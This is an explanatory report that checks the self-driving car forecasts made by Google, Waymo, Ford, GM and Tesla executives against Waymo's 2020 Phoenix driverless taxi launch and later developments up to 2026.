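# Self-driving car forecasts before Waymo's 2020 Phoenix launch and how they fared

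## What would count as a driverless car, and what opened in Phoenix in October 2020?

On 8 October 2020 Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began offering the public taxi rides with nobody in the driver's seat in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. People who already used its ride-hailing app, Waymo One, could book one that day, and Waymo promised to admit new customers "over the next several weeks". No other company was then selling such rides. Since 2012 the leaders of Google, Waymo, General Motors, Ford and Tesla had been predicting when driverless cars would arrive, and the Phoenix service was the first working example against which anyone could check those dates. The service was small and restricted, so its exact terms matter when checking them.

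### The Phoenix service

The cars were Chrysler Pacifica hybrid minivans, to which Waymo had added cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*, in Transport Topics, put the fleet at more than 300. That figure is probably an upper limit on how many the public could hail, since Waymo did not disclose how many driverless vehicles would be available, according to KTVU's *Waymo removing backup drivers from its autonomous vehicles* (2020). John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters he was worried about meeting demand.

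The minivans covered roughly 50 square miles, an area slightly larger than San Francisco. Before the pandemic, Waymo had offered rides across about 100 square miles, but most of those rides had an employee at the wheel. A robotaxi is a taxi that can carry paying passengers with no human driver, and its service area is the mapped zone outside which it will not drive itself. Waymo's software rejected any trip that started, ended or passed outside this zone. After ten trips in the summer of 2021, Duffy (2021) reported in *We spent two days riding Waymo's driverless taxis* that the zone included parts of Chandler, Tempe and Mesa, and that the minivans stayed off the freeways. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), all of them Waymo staff, reported in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* that the minivans ran day and night within the zone on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per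 hour, except in heavy rain, dust storms and other bad weather.

Waymo opened its driverless service in stages. Since 2019 a few hundred selected members of the public, called early riders, had taken driverless trips under agreements not to talk about them. On 8 October Waymo extended those trips to every existing Waymo One customer (about 1,500 before the pandemic) and let them bring friends and post about the rides. Some newspapers did not clearly separate these stages. The Nation Thailand's *Waymo to launch fully driverless service to the public* (2020) begins by reporting that anyone in the region could download the app and hail a car, and describes the stages only further down. Waymo later added an undated note to its announcement saying that it had worked through the waiting list and that anyone in the United States could now download the app and book. Duffy did so in June 2021 without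 arranging anything with the company, so the service was open to the public by then at the latest.

Passengers paid the same fare with or without an employee in front. According to Digital Trends, a Reuters reporter paid $7.59 for a three-mile ride when Waymo One began in 2018, and Duffy found fares about 10% higher than Uber's and Lyft's. Removing the driver had not yet made rides cheap, although most analysts expected that it eventually would, according to Axios' *With baby steps, Waymo launches first self-driving taxi service* (2018).

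Nobody could drive the minivans remotely, but Waymo had a remote assistance team that could advise the software while it did all the steering and braking. According to Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, the software could contact this team when it detected an unexpected situation. An employee would then confirm what the sensors had picked up or supply context, and could also direct the car to pull over and stop. By Waymo's account, the software needed no remote help with anything that involved safety or required a split-second response.

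SAE International, the engineering body whose vocabulary the industry uses, draws the same line between remote assistance and remote driving. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a car that stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed. If the same person worked the brakes and steering over a wireless link, SAE would class that as remote driving, which it does not regard as automation. A car that receives only remote assistance is still driverless in the usual sense of having no human behind the wheel. Even so, remote help provoked alarmed headlines in 2026, as The Autopian complained in *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*.

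Advice is not always enough. Duffy recounts that in May 2021 a minivan with a passenger on board failed to handle a construction zone and blocked traffic. Waymo sent a crew to recover it, but the van set off again in front of them.

Waymo's public rides in October 2020 had no safety drivers, the employees who sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. This was partly because of Covid, as Waymo was still fitting barriers between the front and back rows. Once the barriers were in, it planned to bring safety drivers back on some rides to add capacity and serve a larger area. Krafcik expected the driverless period to last several weeks, "perhaps a month or more". Safety drivers also returned in bad weather. Shortly after his trip, Duffy opened the app during a flash-flood watch and found a notice that someone would be in the driver's seat.

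So what opened in Phoenix was a taxi service, and nobody could buy one of the cars. Waymo owned the fleet and kept it under its own control, and Webb and colleagues contrast that arrangement with cars built for sale, which would have to cope with a broad range of conditions after leaving the developer's hands. It was not a city-wide service either. The app greeted new users with the message that Waymo was "fully autonomous in Metro Phoenix", which Duffy thought generous for a corner of the suburbs. (By 2024 the area had grown to 315 square miles and included downtown, according to Waymo's *Redefine how you move around Phoenix*.)

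### Levels of automation, and the person in the front seat

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, based on who does which part of the driving and whether the system works only within set limits. People most often confuse levels 2, 4 and 5.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, while a human watches the road and has to be ready to step in at any moment. Tesla's driver-assistance software is an example, so the person in the seat is still the driver, however capable the software looks. Tesla began releasing a new test version to customers in the same month that Waymo opened its taxis, as the Daily Herald reported in *Waymo seeks to calm doubts about driverless cars with data trove*.

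At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set limits. If a part fails, or the car is about to reach one of those limits, the system brings the car to a safe stop without needing a human to respond. (At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over on request.) The Phoenix minivans were Level 4, with limits on area, road type and weather.

A Level 5 car can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could. Nobody had built one by October 2020. SAE International gives the example of an owner who sends the car to an airport to collect several relatives and bring them home. Such a car may still pull over in a white-out snowstorm or at a flooded road, because a human driver would have to stop there too.

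A vehicle's automation level alone is a poor measure of how hard it was to achieve. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades. A "Level 4" announcement is therefore informative only if it also specifies the streets, speeds and weather in which the vehicle can drive itself.

It also doesn't specify whether anyone is in the driver's seat. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, based on what they designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that a system designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. A company can therefore truthfully say it has run Level 4 cars on public roads for years, even if every car had a test driver. Telling a test from a driverless service requires knowing whether anyone is in the driver's seat.

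The difference matters because a safety driver's interventions hide how the car would have fared without one. Schwall and colleagues tried to estimate this for Phoenix, using data from 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 and only 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. In all of that driving, the cars had 18 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, many of them trivial. The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the software had kept control each time a safety driver took over, and found 29 further contacts. None of the 47, real or simulated, was of a kind they would expect to cause severe or life-threatening injury. There were more simulated contacts than actual ones, which suggests that the safety drivers were preventing many. The 29 is an estimate based on the company's own models of how other road users would have reacted,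 and a different model could give a different number.

When a car has a safety driver, safety depends partly on that person's attention, which can lapse. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe with her bicycle. According to the authorities, the employee monitoring the car was looking at her phone. Without a safety driver, safe driving depends entirely on the software. Webb and colleagues write that Waymo examines no decision in greater detail than the decision to remove the safety driver.

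The definition of "driverless" also changes the count of rides. In early 2020 Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Phoenix, of which 5% to 10%, or between 50 and 200, were driverless. Anyone who cited the total as evidence that driverless taxis had arrived would have overstated the number of driverless rides at least tenfold.

### How to judge a forecast

A promise of "self-driving cars" by a given year is ambiguous. SAE International advises against the term because people use it to mean a car with no driver present, a car that no human is driving, or a car whose system does any part of the driving. Waymo counts miles with a safety driver as self-driving miles.

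A second ambiguity is whether the verb in a statement expresses a forecast or a target. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and a target is what a company is trying to do. Krafcik's remark that every ride would be driverless for the next several weeks was a forecast that could prove wrong. Waymo's plan to reintroduce safety drivers later that year was closer to a target. When Krafcik said that he would "love the opportunity" to bring the service to California, and declined to say when other cities would get it, he gave neither. Many company statements are both. A company that says "we will launch in 2021" is announcing an intention and predicting that it will succeed. Missing a target means that a plan failed, which is less serious than having told the public something false, so a verdict should take the speaker's wording into account.

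The statements of 2012 to 2019 become checkable once they are split into four parts:

- the date;
- the product, which may be a car for sale or a taxi, with or without a safety driver;
- the place;
- the scale, meaning how many cars or customers.

Each part gets its own answer. Any condition the speaker attached, such as regulatory approval, also needs noting, because a forecast whose condition was never met has not really been tested.

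Suppose the head of a technology company had said in 2016, "By the end of 2020 people in Phoenix will get around in self-driving cars, if the state allows it." The real Phoenix service fulfilled that forecast only on a generous reading.

| Part | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Date: end of 2020 | Met. Existing customers could ride from 8 October | Uncertain. New customers were to follow within weeks, and had certainly done so by June 2021 |
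| Product: "self-driving cars" | Met. A taxi with no safety driver | Failed. No such car was on sale |
| Place: "Phoenix" | Met. Suburbs in the metropolitan area | Failed. No service downtown |
| Scale: "people will get around" | Met. Customers could use it for everyday trips inside the zone | Failed. A few hundred minivans could not carry a city |

The speaker can't use the condition to excuse a wrong forecast, because Arizona regulated driverless cars lightly and Waymo only had to inform the state's transportation department before going ahead. If the state had forbidden the service, the forecast would have gone untested.

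On an even looser reading, in which a car with a safety driver counts as self-driving, the forecast would have come true in December 2018, nearly two years before the October 2020 opening. That month, Waymo One began charging the public for rides with an employee in the driver's seat. But if the speaker meant the company's own cars, as chief executives usually do, Waymo's success doesn't count and all four parts of the forecast fail.

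The fair reading of a forecast depends on what else the speaker said at the time. If an executive talked in the same interview about customers sleeping on the way to work, cars with safety drivers don't fulfil the forecast. A forecast of a pilot in a few neighbourhoods should not be judged by whether the service covered a whole city. Where the speaker's words support both readings, this report keeps both results. For every forecast, it also records what was running on the date named and when the promised product arrived, if it has, because a forecast that came true a year late is a different kind of error from one that is still unfulfilled in 2026.

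## How did Google's and Waymo's own dates turn out?

Google started its self-driving car project in secret in 2009. On 25 September 2012, California's governor, Jerry Brown, rode to the company's headquarters in one of the cars and signed a law opening the way for tests on the state's roads. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who was championing the project, told the audience when he expected the public to get the technology.

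### Brin's five years, or ten

Reporters gave different versions of Brin's forecast. Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012) quotes him as saying you could "count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology. *California Legalizes Self-Driving Cars* (2012), on the car-shopping site Cars.com, gives the same sentence but has "ordinary people" driving the cars. Consumer Watchdog's *Jerry Brown Signs Driverless Car Bill* says the technology would be widely available within a handful of years. The boldest version is IKSMEDIA's *Google promises autonomous cars for all within five years* (2012), which adds that Brin's engineers looked unhappy about it. Chea's *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill*, for the Associated Press, gives a much longer period, reporting that Brin predicted commercial availability within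 a decade.

The five-year and ten-year periods may both be accurate, because Brin expected the cars to reach people in stages. He said a "broad subset" of Google's employees would test them within a year, and the general public would get them "several years after that". Five years could have been his estimate for when the first members of the public would get the cars, and ten years a cautious upper limit for when a product would be on the market.

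He was clearer about the product. In the same speech he talked about cars carrying blind people and people too drunk to drive, and about a car that drops its owner off and then "takes somebody somewhere else". None of that works with an employee in the driver's seat, so he wasn't describing a ride with a safety driver, even if such a ride would count as an "experience".

Google was a long way from such a car. Its dozen vehicles had logged over 300,000 miles, and Brin said they had driven about 50,000 of those without a safety-critical intervention by a human, which he called "not good enough". (IKSMEDIA reported this as 50,000 miles without anyone taking the wheel, a much stronger claim.) A week later, a public radio report carried by GBH (2012) said the cars still had trouble with snow and temporary road signs, and that the software could detect a pedestrian at the roadside but had little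 ability to predict what the person might do next. The car its reporter had ridden in the previous winter could not reverse. Brin also said the car made the driver take over in construction zones.

Steve Mahan had the experience Brin described well within Brin's five years. In October 2015 Mahan, who is blind and is a former director of a centre for blind people in California, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in Firefly, a small Google prototype with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Waymo calls this the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. It was a demonstration, and no service followed in Austin at the time.

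The five years ended in September 2017. By then Waymo, the company Alphabet had formed from Google's project, had been giving rides to early riders in the Phoenix area for five months, always with a test driver in the vehicle. Brin was right on the loosest reading, but he was about three years too early for the car he described, since the public driverless service opened eight years and two weeks after the speech. The IKSMEDIA version, with cars for everyone, has still not come true in 2026.

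The ten-year version did better, because Waymo had been selling driverless rides for almost two years by its deadline of September 2022. That counts as "commercially available" if the product is a taxi ride, and Brin's description of a car going off to fetch another passenger suggests he had something like a taxi in mind. If he meant a car people could buy, the Phoenix service does not fulfil the forecast.

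### Urmson's son and the driving licence

In the autumn of 2015, Google invited journalists to ride in its prototypes. One asked when people might be able to buy one of the cars. "I have a 12-year-old son," replied Chris Urmson, the project's director and one of the two engineers who had been leading it in 2012. "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license." Californians can get a licence at 16, so Levin (2015), in *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think*, took this to mean four years. Most car executives were then predicting a decade or more.

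Urmson called it a goal, so it is fairest to treat it as a target. It was demanding, because a teenager can do without a licence only if driverless cars cover nearly all the journeys he would otherwise have driven where he lives. The target was missed. In late 2019 nobody could buy a driverless car from Google or Waymo. Waymo was running a paid taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs, mostly with safety drivers, and giving driverless rides to a few hundred early riders there, but a 16-year-old in California could not rely on either to get around.

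By 2019 Urmson had left Google and founded Aurora, a company that develops self-driving software, and his timelines had become much longer. In an interview with Slate, summarised in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he expected "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles" within five years and robot cars in a handful of cities and towns in about five to ten years. He thought it would take 30 to 50 years for them to be everywhere. His shorter-term forecasts have held up well. Waymo had over 300 minivans in Phoenix in October 2020, and by late October 2026, about seven years after the interview, it was operating in 15 American cities, already more than a handful. His 30-to-50-year forecast can't be checked before mid-century.

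### Krafcik's driverless minivans

John Krafcik, whom Google had hired in September 2015, made his main announcement at a technology conference in Lisbon on 7 November 2017, saying that Waymo had taken the test drivers out of some of its minivans in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb. "This wasn't just a one-time ride or a demo," he added. Korosec (2017) reported in *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service* that about 100 minivans were driving around a limited zone without test drivers. Early riders would be the first passengers, and a commercial service for the public would follow. The zone would eventually cover about 600 square miles of greater Phoenix.

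Krafcik was reporting a real achievement and forecasting what would follow, but the achievement was not the start of large-scale driverless operation. Waymo recorded 65,000 driverless miles in Phoenix between January 2019 and September 2020, or about one mile per van per day when shared among 100 minivans.

The forecast had no date until the following spring, when Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced a partnership with Waymo on 27 March and stated that Waymo would launch a self-driving service for members of the public "later this year". The preceding sentence of the announcement describes Waymo's cars as having "no one in the front seat". Waymo launched the service on time, in December 2018, but with an employee in the front seat. Ordinary customers did not get rides with that seat empty, the feature that had made the promise newsworthy, until 22 months later.

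It is less certain when early riders began travelling without a test driver. In *Here's Your Early Look at Waymo's Next Self-Driving Car*, Korosec (2018) wrote in March 2018 that Waymo had recently started carrying some of them this way. Waymo said in October 2020 that its Pacificas had been giving paid driverless rides "for the last year", which suggests that those rides began in 2019. Both accounts can be true if the 2018 rides were free trials or too few to count as a service. By the time of the later rides, the riders had signed secrecy agreements, so outsiders had little means of checking how well the cars performed.

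| Step | When Waymo reached it | Time since 7 November 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Some early riders travel without a test driver | By late March 2018 | Under 5 months |
| Public can pay for rides, with safety drivers | December 2018 | 13 months |
| Paid driverless rides for early riders, under secrecy agreements | 2019 | About 2 years |
| Driverless rides for all existing Waymo One customers | 8 October 2020 | 35 months |
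| Anyone can download the app and book | By June 2021 | 43 months at most |
| Service area of 600 square miles in Phoenix | Not reached by September 2026 | Nearly 9 years so far |

Progress between these steps was slow. In early 2020, more than two years after Lisbon, at least nine in ten of Waymo's rides still had a safety driver. The service that opened that October covered about 50 square miles, a twelfth of the area Krafcik had described. The Phoenix zone covered 350 square miles in September 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). That is less than three fifths of Krafcik's 600 square miles, but he gave no date for reaching that area, so Waymo has not missed a deadline.

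### Twenty thousand Jaguars

Waymo also set out its most ambitious numbers with the March 2018 partnership. Up to 20,000 electric Jaguar I-PACE cars would be built "in the first two years of production", join the driverless fleet from 2020, and serve "a potential one million trips per day". The Associated Press's *Waymo to buy 20,000 Jaguars for robotic ride-hailing service* (2018) gives the delivery period as 2020 to 2022 and estimates the cars' cost at $1.4 billion at list price. Waymo had equipped about 600 minivans by then, and Fiat Chrysler had announced in January that it would supply thousands more.

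A million trips a day shared among 20,000 cars is 50 trips per car, or one every 29 minutes around the clock, which would be hard to achieve. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analysed data from California's public utilities regulator. In the third quarter of 2026, the average ride with a passenger was 4.25 miles long, and 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the state were driven with no rider aboard. At those rates, a car doing 50 trips would drive about 410 miles a day. Even if it never stopped to charge, be cleaned or pick anyone up, it would have to average 17 miles per hour for 24 hours.

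Waymo's cars actually provide far fewer rides. In September 2026 they completed 1,528,823 rides in California, or about 51,000 a day. Herger lists over 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and over 900 in Los Angeles, so each car averaged at most about 24 rides a day. At that rate, 20,000 cars would have provided fewer than half a million trips a day.

Waymo never had 20,000 cars. The public in Phoenix was still riding in Chrysler minivans in October 2020. The last Jaguars were due by the end of 2022, and Waymo's ride totals show how far the service was from the plan at that point. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, quotes a company statement from February 2026 that it had given 15 million rides in 2025 and just over 20 million in total. That leaves about five million for all the years before 2025, probably most of them in 2024. At a million trips a day, Waymo would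 have given that many rides in five days.

A June 2026 recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, and the Miami Herald reported in May that most of the cars in use were Jaguars. So the Jaguar fleet had reached less than a fifth of the 2018 figure, more than three years after deliveries were supposed to end. Waymo will probably never reach that figure with Jaguars, since it is moving on to other models. In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Waymo had opened rides to the public in a new vehicle called Ojai, the first with its sixth-generation system.

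None of this makes the announcement strictly false, because "up to 20,000" is a maximum and "potential" describes a capacity. Krafcik was similarly careful, saying, according to Korosec, that Waymo would "theoretically" be able to provide a million trips. The Associated Press dropped most of that caution and wrote that the cars "will provide up to 1 million rides per day". Still, a company does not publish a figure like that unless it wants people to plan around it, and anyone who did so in 2018 would have expected a service many times larger than the one that existed in 2022. The announcement was the worst of Waymo's statements as a guide to scale, much worse than its dates for opening in Phoenix.

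### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo has nonetheless become large by the standards of 2020. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put its total at 14 cities then, and Hong counted 15 by the end of October. Counts vary by one or two depending on whether San José is treated as separate from San Francisco. The number of vehicles in Waymo's recall filings rose to 4,488 in November.

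Waymo's rides have grown faster than the number of cities it serves. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting site, lists 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, over 400,000 in February 2026 and 500,000 in late March. Alphabet then gave no weekly number on its July or October earnings calls. On 17 November, a Waymo spokesperson gave the latest company-wide figure, still "more than half a million" a week, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). That is at least 71,000 rides a day, about 7% of the million a day that Waymo suggested in 2018.

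Herger's estimate of around four million rides a month is nearly twice as high and is probably wrong. It starts from 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco area, but Hubbard's figures for all of California are under 1.3 million a month in July and August. FutureSearch estimates the true total at 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week. Even 700,000 a week would be a tenth of the 2018 figure.

Even with Waymo selling rides at this scale, the division that holds it and Alphabet's other side businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's share of either figure.

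The service also still can't handle every kind of driving. Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025, stopped them in May 2026, resumed in July and stopped again in November. On 5 November three of its driverless cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and a day later another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding up traffic. The state then banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their repeated entry into active construction zones an imminent hazard. Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market that had them and kept testing there with trained staff behind the wheel. In 2012, Google's software had handed control back to Brin at construction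 zones, and he told an audience then that he "pretty quickly got sick of that."

Waymo has continued to set targets, including a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, one-seventh of the million a day it had talked about eight years earlier. FutureSearch considers reaching that target highly improbable, because freeways are closed to Waymo's customers and the reported total hasn't changed since March. It expects Alphabet to report about 650,000 rides a week when the company next gives a figure.

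## How did the dates set by Ford, GM Cruise and Tesla turn out?

Ford promised a driverless taxi for 2021, General Motors for 2019 and Tesla for 2020. None had one in public service by its date. By late 2026 Ford and General Motors had abandoned robotaxis and were selling driver-assistance systems that a human has to supervise. Tesla, which had made the most extravagant promise, was running a small driverless service.

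### Ford's car without a steering wheel

On 16 August 2016 Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, set 2021 as the date for the company's first driverless car. In the press release, reproduced in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016), Ford announced its "intent" to have a Level 4 vehicle working in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service that year. The car would have no steering wheel or pedals and would be "available in high volumes". Ford did not name a city. Durbin reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (2016) that private buyers would get the car later.

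The word "intent" makes this a target, but Ford also expected to meet it. Fields was confident the company could develop the technology in time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In race to get driverless cars on the road, Ford speeds ahead*. In 2022 Ford said that when it invested in self-driving technology in 2017, it had anticipated bringing Level 4 "broadly to market by 2021", Just Auto reported. Fields attached mild conditions. City governments would have to help with regulation and infrastructure, which he expected, and consumers would need time to trust the cars.

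Ford took a big risk by deciding to skip the intermediate stages of automation. Its engineers had found no way to keep drivers alert in a car that mostly drives itself but hands back control when it meets an obstacle. Raj Nair, the chief technical officer, said Ford considered such systems dangerous, had "abandoned the stepping-stone approach of driver-assist technologies" and would remove the driver altogether. Dillon Blake, a transport consultant, told Durbin it was like going "all in" in Las Vegas, because a company that moves in steps can make corrections along the way.

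Jim Hackett, who replaced Fields in 2017, in effect dropped the promise of high volumes in April 2019. "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles," he told the Detroit Economic Club. Naughton, who covered the speech for Bloomberg, reported that Hackett kept the 2021 date but expected the first car to have only "narrow" uses inside a mapped zone.

A year later, in April 2020, Ford moved the launch to 2022, saying it needed to study how Covid would change its customers' behaviour. Fox Business' *Ford delays autonomous vehicle service to 2022* reported a quarterly loss of $368 million at the division that included the self-driving programme. The pandemic may have contributed to the delay, but Hackett had admitted the overestimate well before it began, and Waymo opened its Phoenix service during it.

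Ford's self-driving cars in 2021 ran on software from Argo AI, a Pittsburgh company. Ford had agreed in 2017 to invest $1 billion in Argo and later owned it jointly with Volkswagen. In July 2021, Ford, Argo and the ride-hailing company Lyft announced a service in Miami for later that year. It would be the "biggest commercial rollout of robot rides", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ford, Lyft and Argo team up to deploy robotaxis* (2021). But the service would start with safety drivers, and the companies gave no date for removing them, according to AP's *Ford, Argo AI to Deploy Autonomous Vehicles on Lyft Network*.

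It is unclear whether the Miami launch fell in 2021. RTTNews' *Lyft, Ford And Argo AI To Launch Autonomous Rideshare Service In Miami* (2021) still described the rides as coming "later this year" on 17 December. Intelligent Transport's *Lyft and partners launch autonomous ride-share service in Miami* (2022) shows that they were running by 10 January. Ford may therefore have met its 2021 date by a few days, if any autonomous ride service counts. But it had promised a car without a steering wheel, and these cars had an employee sitting behind one. Waymo had by then been selling driverless rides for over a year.

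In May 2022, Argo took the safety drivers out of some cars in Miami and Austin, which was the closest Ford came to what Fields had announced. The trips ran only in daylight during business hours (Argo AI, 2022). The passengers were employees who hailed the cars through a test app, according to *Argo AI to Run Driverless Robotaxis in Austin and Miami* (Hope, 2022).

Five months later, on 26 October 2022, Ford said it was winding Argo down and took a $2.7 billion charge on the investment. Argo had more than 2,000 workers that July and could not find new investors, according to Naughton and Raymunt (2022), in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*. Jim Farley, by then chief executive, explained the decision on Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022). He said the industry had put an estimated $100 billion or more into Level 4, but "no one has defined a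 profitable business model at scale." Doug Field, the technology chief, also told reporters that self-driving cars needed a breakthrough before they would work, and further advances before anyone could deploy them widely (AP, 2022).

Farley moved several hundred Argo staff to a Level 3 version of BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. A Level 3 car hands control back to its driver, an arrangement Nair had called dangerous. Ford's strategy is now to develop these intermediate systems. In December 2026 Ford announced that an electric pickup due the next year at $28,350 would carry the hardware for supervised hands-free driving on highways, according to *‘The price is really the point’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

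### General Motors and Cruise

General Motors bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016. On 30 November 2017, GM told investors that it expected a "commercial launch at scale" of self-driving cars with no human backup driver in big cities in 2019, AP reported. GM did not say how many cars it would launch or in which cities.

In Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017), Dan Ammann, then GM's president, said that "if we continue on our current rate of change", GM would be ready in 2019 to deploy the technology on a large scale "in the most complex environments". He also said that safety would ultimately determine when the driver came out of the car.

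The first condition does little to excuse GM. A regulator's refusal would have been outside the company's control, but GM was forecasting how fast Cruise would improve. There were signs that the remaining problems were hard. Two days before the presentation, Cruise gave reporters rides in its Chevrolet Bolts, which drove cautiously through San Francisco and had trouble with double-parked cars and traffic cones. The remark about safety is a better defence, because in it GM warned investors that it would wait if the cars weren't good enough.

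GM had strong reasons to sound confident to investors. Its finance chief, Chuck Stevens, said the self-driving business could become bigger than making and selling cars, with better margins. He expected the cost of a ride to fall from about $2.50 a mile to under $1 by 2025. Ammann wanted to be early because the cars needed experience on the road to improve.

In April 2019 Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, declined to repeat the goal of a commercial launch in 2019. On 24 July Ammann, who had moved over to run Cruise, dropped the goal without setting a new date, as White reported in *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019* (2019). Ammann explained in a blog post, reproduced by The Auto Channel (2019), that Cruise needed many more miles of testing to show that its cars performed well enough and were safe, which would take it past the end of the year. He still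 told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that he saw "a clear line of sight" to regulatory approval and a launch in San Francisco.

Ammann attributed the delay to testing. Regulators were also holding up part of the plan. Cruise had hoped to run 2,500 cars without steering wheels or other controls, according to VentureBeat, and the federal government had left GM's request for permission undecided for more than a year. That does not explain the missed date, because the Bolts that Cruise was testing had ordinary controls and needed no such exemption.

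GM did not deliver the product, location or scale it had promised. At the end of 2019, Cruise had no public service and was still testing with safety drivers, while Waymo's early riders were taking driverless trips in Phoenix. Cruise had 180 cars in July, according to Axios' *GM's Cruise*.

Cruise eventually built what GM had described, on a smaller scale. It began testing without drivers in San Francisco in late 2020, about a year before Ammann's interview with Fortune (2021). On 1 February 2022 it opened free driverless rides there to members of the public, 25 months after the end of 2019. California let it start charging for rides that June, at first with no more than 30 cars, in part of the city, between 10 pm and 6 am. In August 2023 the state allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

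That expansion lasted less than three months. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. On 24 October California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Two days later Cruise halted driverless trips in every city. It then recalled 950 cars to change their software, so even at its peak the fleet was well short of the 2,500 cars Cruise had once hoped for.

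Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public. On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It had spent more than $10 billion on the business. On a generous reading, GM's forecast came true between two and a half and four years late, but paid driverless rides lasted 16 months.

In 2017 GM planned to turn the Chevrolet Bolt into a robotaxi. It later folded Cruise's engineering into its own driver-assistance work. According to Lichtenberg, in 2026 GM was advertising the new Bolt, at $35,655 with the Super Cruise system, as America's most affordable vehicle with hands-free driving.

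### Tesla's million robotaxis

On 22 April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that "next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road". No one else had promised anything near that number so soon. (Waymo's plan for 20,000 Jaguars was a fiftieth of the size.)

Musk could name such a figure because Tesla's customers had already bought most of the cars he planned to use as taxis. An over-the-air software update would let the cars drive themselves, and owners could add their cars to a Tesla ride-hailing network when they weren't using them. Tesla would take 25% to 30% of the fares and supply its own cars where too few owners took part. Tesla estimated that each car could make about $30,000 a year in gross profit.

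This made expansion almost free, but the plan depended entirely on the software. A working update could put a million taxis on the road within weeks. The plan had no intermediate stage in which a few hundred cars served one suburb, so if the update failed, there would be no taxis at all.

Musk cautioned that he did not expect regulators to give approval everywhere in 2020, but he was confident of getting it somewhere. His caveat allows for a service limited to a few states, but not for having no service at all. Approval somewhere was not a difficult condition to meet, given how lightly Arizona regulated driverless cars.

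People have interpreted Tesla's million-car forecast in different ways. Axios described the plan that July as a million "full self-driving" cars on the road, which could mean cars equipped to drive themselves rather than cars already doing so. Tesla had begun fitting a new self-driving computer that spring and said its new cars had all the hardware they needed. Its delivery reports make it possible to check each interpretation as of the end of 2020.

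| What "a million robotaxis" might mean | Tesla at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|
| Cars with suitable cameras, able to take the new computer | Met: about 1.2 million delivered since the start of 2017 |
| Cars with the new computer already fitted | Close: about 800,000 delivered since April 2019, plus an unknown number of older cars with replacements |
| Cars able to drive without supervision | None |
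| Cars working as robotaxis | None |

Musk's forecast was right only if he was referring to hardware alone, and his own words suggest he wasn't. At the same event he said that by the middle of 2020 the million cars would have complete software, reliable enough that nobody in the car would need to pay attention. At the end of that year Tesla had only the supervised test version it had begun releasing in October. In November a Tesla lawyer wrote to California's motor vehicle department that neither of the company's driver-assistance packages was an autonomous system. Waymo's service in Phoenix had been open for about two months by then.

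Even the hardware claim later became doubtful. In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would have to replace the 2019 computer in the cars of customers who had bought its self-driving software. So most of the cars in the table's first two rows probably never had all the hardware a robotaxi would need.

Musk has given different explanations for the missed date. In April 2020 he wrote that the software still looked on track for that year and that regulatory approval was "the big unknown". In July 2021 he wrote instead that driving in general required solving a large part of real-world artificial intelligence, and that he "didn't expect it to be so hard". The second explanation fits the evidence much better, because a letter from Tesla's own lawyer shows that the company had no driverless system for a regulator to approve in 2020.

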